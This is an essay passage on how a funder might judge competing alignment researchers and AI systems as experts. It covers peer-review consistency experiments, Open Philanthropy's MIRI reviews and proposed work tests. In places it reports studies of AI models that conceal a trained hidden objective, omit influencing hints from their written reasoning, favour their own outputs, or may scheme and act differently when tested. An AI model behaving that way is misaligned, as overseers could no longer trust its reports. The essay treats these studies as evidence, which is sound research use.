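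Levy compares novices who judge such disputes to experts who judge fields outside their own. Neither has the knowledge to judge reliably. People who use the criteria mostly extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates. Someone who starts by trusting unreliable institutions can apply the criteria just as carefully and end up trusting unreliable people. Levy would rather change the environment, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

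Levy's argument is most persuasive for long-running disputes, since criteria that could easily settle a dispute would usually have done so already. A funder with two new applications has not yet done even the easy checks, such as looking for an invented degree or a hidden sponsor, which take no knowledge of alignment. But the funder is worse off than the public in Levy's examples in one respect. Climate science has a mainstream whose endorsement people can trust, while alignment has nothing comparable on its most disputed questions. The criteria can help the funder reject some bad candidates, but probably not choose between the theorist and the experimentalist.

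It therefore matters how much weight the funder gives to a candidate's opinion. Some philosophers hold that an expert's testimony should replace a novice's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Lackey objects that this would make it rational for people raised in a cult to accept its teachings, and would leave them no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim. She prefers to think of experts as advisers, so a funder who follows her can take a candidate's advice seriously and still reject it if the evidence against it is strong.

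### The same evidence for an AI system

The AI system that offered to judge the two proposals can also produce arguments, endorsements and credentials. Its fluency is weak evidence of expertise, because a language model can reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject without having thought about it. The funder could ask it to argue for each applicant in separate conversations. If both cases are equally convincing, its persuasiveness doesn't show which applicant is better.

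An AI system's credentials are mostly benchmark scores, reports by its developer and papers that reviewers have accepted. A high exam score is evidence of a person's ability partly because people who can answer the questions can usually do related work. That inference is less secure for a model, which may have been trained on similar questions. Benchmarks also need correct answers, so they mostly measure performance on well-defined tasks rather than the judgment the funder wants.

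Developers have a financial interest in their own reports, much as drug companies do in their studies. An accepted paper is more independent evidence, but peer review is fallible, and readers may not be able to tell from the paper how many failed attempts people discarded or how much of the work they did themselves.

Endorsements from other AI systems have the weakness Barnett identified. Copies of one model are like the millions of people who judge chickens by their strut, and models of the same family may share many of the same errors. Developers often build some randomness into a model's answers, so its copies won't always agree. Asking the model many times can reveal which answer it usually gives, but not whether that answer is a consistent mistake.

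Models may also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models judging summaries of news articles show self-preference, which means scoring their own text above text that human judges consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 distinguished their own summaries from those of other models and people more accurately than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference also increased. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Measuring it in conceptual alignment research would be harder, because human experts don't agree on which work is equally good.

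A financial interest and self-preference could also affect the same piece of evidence. Suppose a developer reports that its AI system now leads a large share of the company's research, based on ratings made by the company's own models. The company has a financial interest in the result because it sells the system, and the models' ratings might favor the system because it belongs to the same model family.

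Such a report could be accurate, but outsiders would have more reason to believe it if independent researchers rated a random sample of the same work. Even then, the report would measure how much research the system leads, not how good its judgment is.

An AI system's interests are harder to investigate than a person's. A funder can look up who employs the experimentalist, but an AI system's description of its own aims is partly a product of training. Developers generally train models to sound helpful and honest, so a model with other aims might describe itself the same way. If so, the description provides almost no evidence of its actual aims.

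Experiments give reason for caution about models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, so both usually left out something that had influenced them.

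*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a more direct test. Researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even by exploiting that system's errors, and also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Because the researchers planted the aim, the experiment does not show how often models acquire hidden aims in ordinary training. But a funder who interviews an AI system has the same limited access as the fourth team.

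Track records are the most promising of the five for an AI system, because people can give it many questions and record its answers before the outcomes are known. But developers replace models often, and a new version may lack the old one's strengths, so the funder should check which version produced the record. A system that can search the web may also, like Max, owe some of its correct answers to human experts.

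| Cue | What it shows for a human | What it shows for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Familiarity with the debate, though rhetorical skill can look similar | Very little if the system can argue equally well for either side |
| Agreement from others | More when the endorsement is surprising and the endorser worked independently | Little when the endorsers are copies or models of the same family |
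| Credentials and appraisals | Knowledge of the literature and of established methods | Ability on tasks like those tested, with a discount for developers' own reports |
| Interests | A reason to discount claims that benefit the candidate | The developer's interests, but little about the system's own aims |
| Stated aims | Something that outsiders can partly check against employment and funding | Very little without access to the system's internal workings or training data |
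| Track record | Skill at the kind of question already settled | The same, but only for the version tested and the tools it had |

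## Rival schools that certify their own experts

Most of the endorsements and credentials a funder sees come from inside a school, which can keep producing them whether or not its ideas are right. Senior members decide which problems matter, train newcomers to work on them, review the newcomers' papers by the same standards, and recommend the best for jobs and grants. In time the newcomers become senior members and train others. Good sciences also work this way, but the process can pass on mistakes, as Goldman pointed out about credentials.

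A list of problems can shape a field for years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Colleagues will recognise a newcomer's progress on any of the five, but a newcomer who thinks they leave out the real difficulty must first persuade people who built their careers on the list.

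Outsiders who hire or fund researchers often add less scrutiny than they seem to. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram's example of a university dean who can't judge candidates from unfamiliar fields and so relies on the department. Members of the department often don't assess the candidate's work either, but count peer-reviewed publications, which leaves the judgment to specialists in the candidate's subfield.

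### Psychoanalytic institutes

Psychoanalysts made this process unusually formal. In the 1920s the Berlin Psychoanalytic Institute developed a training programme that institutes elsewhere adopted. Trainees took courses, treated patients under supervision and underwent analysis themselves. Only training analysts approved by the institute could conduct these analyses. In many institutes, the training analyst also advised the committee that decided whether the trainee could qualify.

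Analysts required trainees to undergo analysis themselves because they believed that an analyst's unconscious reactions could distort what they heard from patients, and that nobody could learn to notice such reactions from a book. But trainees who doubted the theory had to discuss their doubts with someone who accepted it. The training analyst might interpret the doubts as resistance, the theory's term for a patient's unconscious opposition to treatment, and a trainee who wanted to qualify had good reason to accept that interpretation.

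Analysts who disagreed openly could lose the right to train others. In 1941 the New York Psychoanalytic Society removed Karen Horney, a critic of Freud's account of women's psychology, from her position as a training analyst. She resigned with several colleagues and helped found a rival institute. Two years later that institute restricted the teaching of Erich Fromm, who had no medical degree, and he left with a group that founded what became the William Alanson White Institute. By the late 1940s, a New Yorker looking for an analyst could choose among graduates certified by each of the three institutes.

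Psychoanalytic institutes' certificates showed that analysts had completed their training, but not which institute had the better theory. In London, followers of Anna Freud and Melanie Klein argued through much of the Second World War, then agreed to stay in one society with separate training courses. This prevented a split without settling the dispute. When dissenters in a field keep founding new training programmes instead of winning or losing the argument, the field probably has no test that both sides accept.

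### What alignment schools count as progress

Alignment researchers need no licence, and many publish online, where members of other schools can criticise them. The schools overlap but still disagree about what a good result looks like. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an Arb Research project that sorts about 800 links into research agendas, shows how their aims differ.

The funder's theorist belongs to a school called agent foundations. Its members want precise accounts of concepts like agency, optimisation and abstraction. These accounts might help people align a strong superintelligence. For them, progress could be a definition that replaces a vague idea, or a proof that a popular definition has absurd consequences.

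Experimentalists want results from existing models. Some found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or lead it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment, and the finding quickly led to further studies. Others assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers, and test whether people can still get useful work from it safely. Experimentalists count it as progress when they find a behaviour that others can reproduce, or a method that makes bad behaviour rarer.

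Interpretability researchers study models' internal workings, but they disagree about the goal. Those who pursue reverse engineering want a correct explanation. They break a model into components, describe what each one computes and check the description by testing the component's effects. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability care more about whether a tool has a measurable effect on a practical problem, even if the explanation is incomplete. The *Shallow review* gives detecting hidden goals as an example of such a problem.

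An interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because its own tests on practical tasks produced negative results, according to a report listed in the *Shallow review*. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Other researchers carried on, and sparse coding still has 44 listed outputs, more than any other interpretability agenda. Members of a school can evidently discover that a favourite method works less well than they hoped, at least when they choose a task with a clear result.

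A fourth school hopes that AI systems will produce code or control systems along with a formal, quantitative guarantee that this output meets a safety specification, given a model of the world. Its members see progress as a guarantee that covers a more realistic system. An experimentalist would ask whether the world model leaves out whatever goes wrong in practice, while a theorist might ask whether anyone knows how to write the specification.

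One group can see a result as progress while another sees it as a setback. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* gives the example of making models hallucinate (invent facts) less often. Researchers who want models to do tasks reliably, or to stop spreading misinformation, count this as better alignment. Those mainly worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes a system more competent without making its aims safer.

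Even a survey of the field has to rely on someone's list of problems. The *Shallow review*'s website counts how many agendas address each problem on a list from what it calls the "orthodox" view. Twenty-four address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six address the claim that goal-directed systems have reasons to resist shutdown or modification. Six may seem worryingly few to someone who holds the orthodox view, but not to someone who rejects it.

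The review's compilers say they were not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, and think they mostly captured work that is easy to write up. A commenter whose own agenda has an entry reported that three of the outputs listed there had working links but apparently invented titles. The funder can use the review to find researchers, but should check the entries before relying on them.

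### Surveys of alignment researchers

A funder who doesn't want to rely on one school could ask researchers from all of them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. They generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

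This gives the funder only weak evidence in favour of the experimentalist, because people tend to favour the kind of work they do, and nearly all the respondents came through posts on one online forum, LessWrong. Berg and his co-authors work for AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches and so has a stake in the question. They suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious in the short term.

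Respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer. They correctly predicted which research directions the community favoured but misjudged some of its other beliefs. For example, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. Asking one well-connected researcher what the field believes is therefore a poor substitute for a survey.

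*Expert Survey* (2025) put more weight on practical work. Its organisers asked 53 experts about 105 research areas and multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating, for a maximum score of 25. Capability forecasting came first, and six of the top ten areas involved evaluating dangerous capabilities. This method favours areas where researchers already know how to proceed. If experts rated foundational theory 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, it would score 10, far below the 19 for evaluations of cyber capabilities. That 19 seems to rest on only four experts' ratings.

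More recent surveys show how much results depend on whom the organisers ask. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in 2026. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent included technical safety research. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos that promoted similar views, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely.

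Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes someone who trusts a group of people because they believe in the Paleo diet, then treats their agreement about the diet as evidence for it. Choosing them for that belief guaranteed that they would agree, even if each of them reached it independently. A survey of invited experts has the same weakness to the extent that the organisers chose them for their opinions.

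The composition of a panel can reverse a result. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 selected researchers and a group of online forum users to rate the same statements from −5 to +5. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum users −1.2 on the statement that work on AI risks of extreme suffering is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. A commenter counted about five panellists who mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that the panel was unusually concerned with suffering.

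Some people in AI safety think the field is too closed. When researchers discussed the movement's mistakes in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), common themes included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. There was no consensus, though, and only 17 people took part.

### Where a chain of endorsements starts

The funder could ask a trusted adviser whom they respect and follow the endorsements from there, instead of surveying the field. Suppose the adviser belongs to school A, and schools A and B have the same number of researchers, of equal quality. Each school gives 90 percent of its endorsements to its own members.

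Search engines have ranked web pages by a method that suits this problem. Imagine a token that passes from researcher to researcher. At each step, it returns to school A with probability 0.15, and otherwise it follows one of its current holder's endorsements, chosen at random. The proportion of time that it spends in a school is that school's share of the trust. If a is A's share in the long run, then

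a = 0.15 + 0.85 × [0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)]

The bracket combines the token's chance of staying in A with its chance of crossing from B. Solving the equation gives a = 0.235 ÷ 0.32, or about 73 percent. If the funder had started with an adviser from B, A would have received 27 percent.

| Endorsements given within each school | A's share, starting from A | A's share, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
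| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 98% | 91% | 9% |

The researchers are equally good in every row, so the ranking reflects only where the funder started, and this effect grows as the schools become more closed. If the token returned to each school equally often, each would get half the trust, which would be fair but would not help the funder choose. The method is more useful within a school, because theorists may well know which of their colleagues do careful work by theorists' standards.

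### Judges from outside the school

Endorsements from a rival school deserve more weight than endorsements from a researcher's own school. Suppose members of school A endorse 95 percent of their good colleagues and 85 percent of their mediocre ones, while members of school B endorse 30 percent of A's good researchers and 5 percent of its mediocre ones. If a funder thinks a researcher in A is equally likely to be good or mediocre, an endorsement from A raises the probability that the researcher is good from 50 to 53 percent, while one from B raises it to 86 percent.

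A rival's endorsement may cover only part of the work. An experimentalist might praise a theorist's proofs and still think they have nothing to do with safety, so funders should ask what the rival admires. Some good researchers will also get few such endorsements because other schools find their work hard to understand. Separate reviewer pools, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends, could give these researchers more competent reviewers, but would also remove one of the few occasions when a school has to convince outsiders.

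Rival schools can agree on what to study more easily than on who does it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers both system evaluations and verification, so experimentalists and researchers who want formal guarantees can each find their work on the list. A funder who uses the list still has to decide whose results to trust.

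A panel from neighbouring fields has less at stake in the dispute. A statistician can check whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion, and a logician can check a proof. But panel members would bring their own fields' standards, such as benchmarks in machine learning and theorems in mathematics, so the choice of panel may decide the outcome. The funder could let each applicant veto some proposed members, and it could ask the panel only narrow questions, such as whether the experiment could have come out differently if the hypothesis were false. The verdict would still lack the authority of a public licence, since either applicant's supporters could reject it.

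Whether outsiders can help also depends on why a school has ignored them. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members have not heard relevant voices, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust them. Hearing the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. The funder could show each applicant a serious criticism from the other school. An applicant who answers the argument or admits not having seen it is easier to correct than one who only explains why the critics can't be trusted.

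### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree investigate the question together, ideally after agreeing on what evidence would change their minds. Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition was a successful example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried the method on AI risk and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

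The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Over eight weeks they discussed their disagreements and looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

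Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The groups were closer on a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 and 30 percent, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

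This small study was about the size of the risk, not which research would reduce it, so it doesn't show that alignment schools could never converge. It does suggest that a few more weeks of discussion probably wouldn't settle the dispute between the theorist and the experimentalist. The funder might get more from paying them to design one experiment together, after each has written down how the possible results would change their views.

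### The case for rival schools

A young field may need researchers who commit to an approach before there is enough evidence to justify it. The theory that electricity was a fluid was only partial, but it led some electricians to the Leyden jar. Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better when some of its members pursue approaches other than the one that looks most promising. A school can give people who pursue a less popular approach the training and colleagues they need to continue.

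Suppose one experimental team has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, and adding a second would raise this to only 45 percent. A theoretical team has a 20 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, funding one team of each kind gives

1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52 percent

It therefore makes sense to fund the theorist too, even if everyone expects the theorist to fail. The exception is when theory would succeed only where the experiments would have succeeded anyway, because the combined chance of success then stays at 40 percent.

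Approaches with different names may still fail in the same ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how several alignment techniques could fail and finds that training a model on human ratings, training it on ratings by other AI systems, and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that model the world without acting as agents, avoids many of these failures but at a higher cost. Supporting three schools that each rely on one of the three similar techniques would give the funder little protection.

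The argument for diversity could favour the theorist even if the funder has only one grant, because other people already pay for many experiments. The *Shallow review* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on improving current models by adjusting their outputs, and most of the industry funds such work. One more experimental team might therefore add little. But the field may have few theorists because theory is unpromising. If the theoretical team's chance of success were 5 percent instead of 20, funding one team of each kind would give a 43 percent chance of success, which is lower than the chance with two experimental teams. Most of the people best placed to estimate the theoretical team's chance belong to one of the rival schools.

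Diversity also helps only if researchers can eventually recognise success and abandon what has failed. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar persuaded most electricians, but no comparable result reunited the psychoanalytic institutes. Before awarding a long grant, the funder could ask the applicant which result in the next few years would lead them to give up the programme, and make later payments depend on the answer.

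## Judging the work itself

The funder could ask qualified people to read each applicant's work instead of relying on endorsements. Their verdicts help only if they depend mostly on the work and not on who reads it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, have tested this twice by having two committees judge the same papers.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first test, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and sent each selected paper to one committee from each group. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that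 anyone else was judging the same papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

If two committees each accepted a share p of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but the disagreement rates make them look more consistent than they were, because most of their agreement was about papers to reject. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 figure comes from only about 40 accepted papers per committee, so the true rate could have been below 40 percent or above 60, but the larger experiment gave almost the same result.

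When two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one accepted had a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that one rejected. An acceptance is some evidence that other reviewers would like the paper too, but a single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of a researcher's ability. Special honours are even less reliable. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other prominent slots, and only three papers were on both lists.

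Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large conference, to simulate second committees for its papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang estimated that they would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of decisions. This is an exploratory estimate by one independent researcher. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, its main version made reviewers look more consistent than they were.

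Some of the disagreement is harmless. The 2021 organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and in 48 percent of responses the members described the paper as borderline. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

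Cortes and Lawrence corrected reviewers' scores for how harsh each reviewer was, and estimated that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. Adding reviewers averages out some of these differences, but each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

Agreement would not prove the reviewers right, either. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. They therefore checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, particularly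 in a field where each school mostly cites itself.

The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but the models could be agreeing only because they share errors.

NeurIPS reviewers mostly work in the same field and share many of its standards. The funder shouldn't expect theorists and experimentalists to agree as often about alignment research.

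### Reviewing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, faced a similar problem in 2016. It was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on agent foundations, the theorist's school. Few people seemed clearly qualified to assess this research, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had others review them.

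Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to verify. The fifth was about systems that reason reliably about computations like their own. The funder had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers, but for one of the papers it found only one outside reviewer with the right background. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, on "logical induction", and asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed that result, after seeing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours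 trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

Reviewers generally found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper as a clear exception. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers considered the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to reducing risks from AI, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. Its reasons for making the smaller grant included uncertainty about its own assessment and the value of having researchers who approach the problem differently.

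The reviews are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were almost no evidence against MIRI, but a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction. Second, Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic adviser. The funder suggested that he might understand the subject better, but he was also closer to MIRI than an outside reviewer would be. The funder had avoided MIRI's older papers partly because Christiano might have collaborated on some of them.

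In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, more than the $3 million it had declined to give a year earlier. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of the logical induction work. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

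This favourable review deserved more weight than one from a member of MIRI's school would have. Still, a funder who keeps consulting qualified people will probably find an enthusiast eventually, so the number of people consulted matters. On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That can be a good reason to fund a long shot, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that MIRI's researchers were experts on making AI safe.

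In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years and wrote that it saw the basic case for and against MIRI much the same as before. Even with good advisers, willing outside reviewers and several years to reconsider, it could not get a clear verdict on the research by having people read it.

### Trials of research by AI systems

Some developers have tested AI systems by submitting their papers for peer review. AI Scientist-v2, for example, produced three papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that such papers are cheap to generate, so a developer could submit many and report only the successes. If each weak paper had a 15 percent chance of acceptance, as papers rejected by one committee had with another in 2021, the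 chance that at least one of ten would be accepted is about 80 percent.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked it to write its own paper answering that question. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the original results online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

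They ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. In each case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the tabular paper a 1, so the authors rejected both.

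The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and based their papers on negative results. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

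The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The tool's results on these two papers do not show that it could recognise good research, because a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well.

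Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different software framework, and found most of the same failures. But they tested only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released their materials, except those that would reveal the still-unpublished paper, and plan to test newer models. Their results are good evidence about how these agents handled two open-ended projects, but weak evidence about AI systems in general. Agents have reportedly done better than people on some alignment tasks with a fixed score, including weak-to-strong generalisation.

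Reviewers can also misjudge an idea because nobody has tried it yet. In an earlier experiment, specialists in natural language processing rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas from either people or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

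Once the ideas had been carried out, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. The result is still a warning for the funder, who has to choose between proposals before anyone carries them out.

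### A sound work test

In a work test, a candidate does a sample of the field's work and other people judge the result. The funder could have a theorist and an experimentalist each set one question that they have studied but not published, and give both questions to every candidate, including the AI system. All candidates should have the same deadline and agree in advance how many attempts they may make, and the funder should count every attempt.

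The next step is to hide who did the work. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than did reviewers of the same papers who could not. The paper also describes a 1982 study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with fictitious, less impressive ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through a new review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious methodological flaws. Prejudice against the new affiliations might explain the rejections, but so might the inconsistency measured at NeurIPS. The study can't distinguish between the two because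 Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a matching set of articles under the original affiliations.

Reviewers may recognise an AI system's work by its style, even with the names removed. To prevent this, one editor could rewrite every submission in the same plain style without changing the argument. The funder could then ask reviewers to guess who wrote each paper. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed and the scores may reflect what they think of AI.

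The funder also needs to know how well the reviewers detect mistakes. It could add several papers to the pile in which a specialist has planted a known error, such as an invalid step in a proof or a comparison that favours one method. Suppose half of all submissions contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 30 percent of such errors and never raise a false alarm, a paper that passes review still has a

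(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41 percent

chance of containing one. If they catch 90 percent, the chance falls to 9 percent. The pile should also include work that specialists have checked carefully and found sound, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Even then, planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of planting, and an AI system's mistakes may be of kinds that human reviewers don't expect.

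The reviewers should come from more than one school and record their scores before they talk to each other. The funder should not simply average these scores, because an average of 6 out of 10 could hide a 9 from theorists and a 3 from experimentalists. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately. This would help because reviewers from rival schools may agree that a proof is valid even if only one group thinks it matters. Their agreement about rigour would be useful evidence of competence, and their disagreement about significance would remain visible.

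Where possible, someone other than the candidate should then carry out the work. An independent team could run the experimentalist's proposed study, or try to use the theorist's definition to predict what a simple system will do. The candidate and the reviewers should first write down the result they expect, so that nobody can reinterpret the idea after it fails. This step takes the most time, since each project in the execution study took more than 100 hours, but the funder can reserve it for the candidates who did best in the earlier steps.

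### Testing AI systems on unpublished conceptual research

Much of conceptual alignment research can't be done this way. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that before people could safely rely on AI systems for such work, the systems would have to be competent even at messy, conceptually confusing tasks that are hard to check. He proposes testing them on unpublished conceptual research.

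The funder could ask several researchers for unpublished arguments, give the AI system only the questions those arguments address, and compare its reasoning with theirs. As with the shadow evaluations, the advantage is that the system cannot simply recall an argument that exists only in someone's private notes.

But the researchers' conclusions may be wrong, so they can't serve as an answer key. An AI system that reaches the same conclusion as a theorist may have good judgment, or it may have learned from the literature what theorists tend to think. Arguments that their authors withdrew after finding a mistake would make better test material. The funder could give the AI system the original argument and see whether it finds the mistake, then check that it doesn't invent equally serious mistakes in arguments that have survived criticism. If researchers from rival schools all accept the correction,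 the result depends less on any one school's view.

Such material is scarce, and each example is fully useful only once, since it may end up in a later model's training data. The test also shows only how the system behaves when tested. Greenblatt mostly assumes that people have separately ruled out systems that scheme against them or behave differently when they notice a test. If they haven't, an AI system could do excellent work on every sample and still give the funder bad advice when it mattered.

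## Testing whether a candidate can pass for an expert

A careful work test could take months, so the funder might instead have some alignment researchers question each candidate for an afternoon and say whether the candidate sounds like one of them. Collins and Evans use a controlled version of this test, called the imitation game, to look for interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language.

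### How the imitation game works

The game started as a parlour entertainment in which a man and a woman, hidden from a judge, answered written questions while one of them pretended to be the other sex. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested giving the pretender's part to a computer, and his proposal led to the modern Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Collins and Evans went back to human players and had them pretend to belong to other groups, such as physicists or blind people.

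A judge who belongs to the group writes the questions. Another member answers them truthfully, and an outsider answers them as a member would. The judge then reads both sets of answers, with the names removed, and decides which set came from the member. Sometimes the organisers also send the answers to other members, who judge them separately.

Judges who only guess will be right about half the time, so pretenders do well if the judges do no better than that. One way to score the game is

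(right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all verdicts

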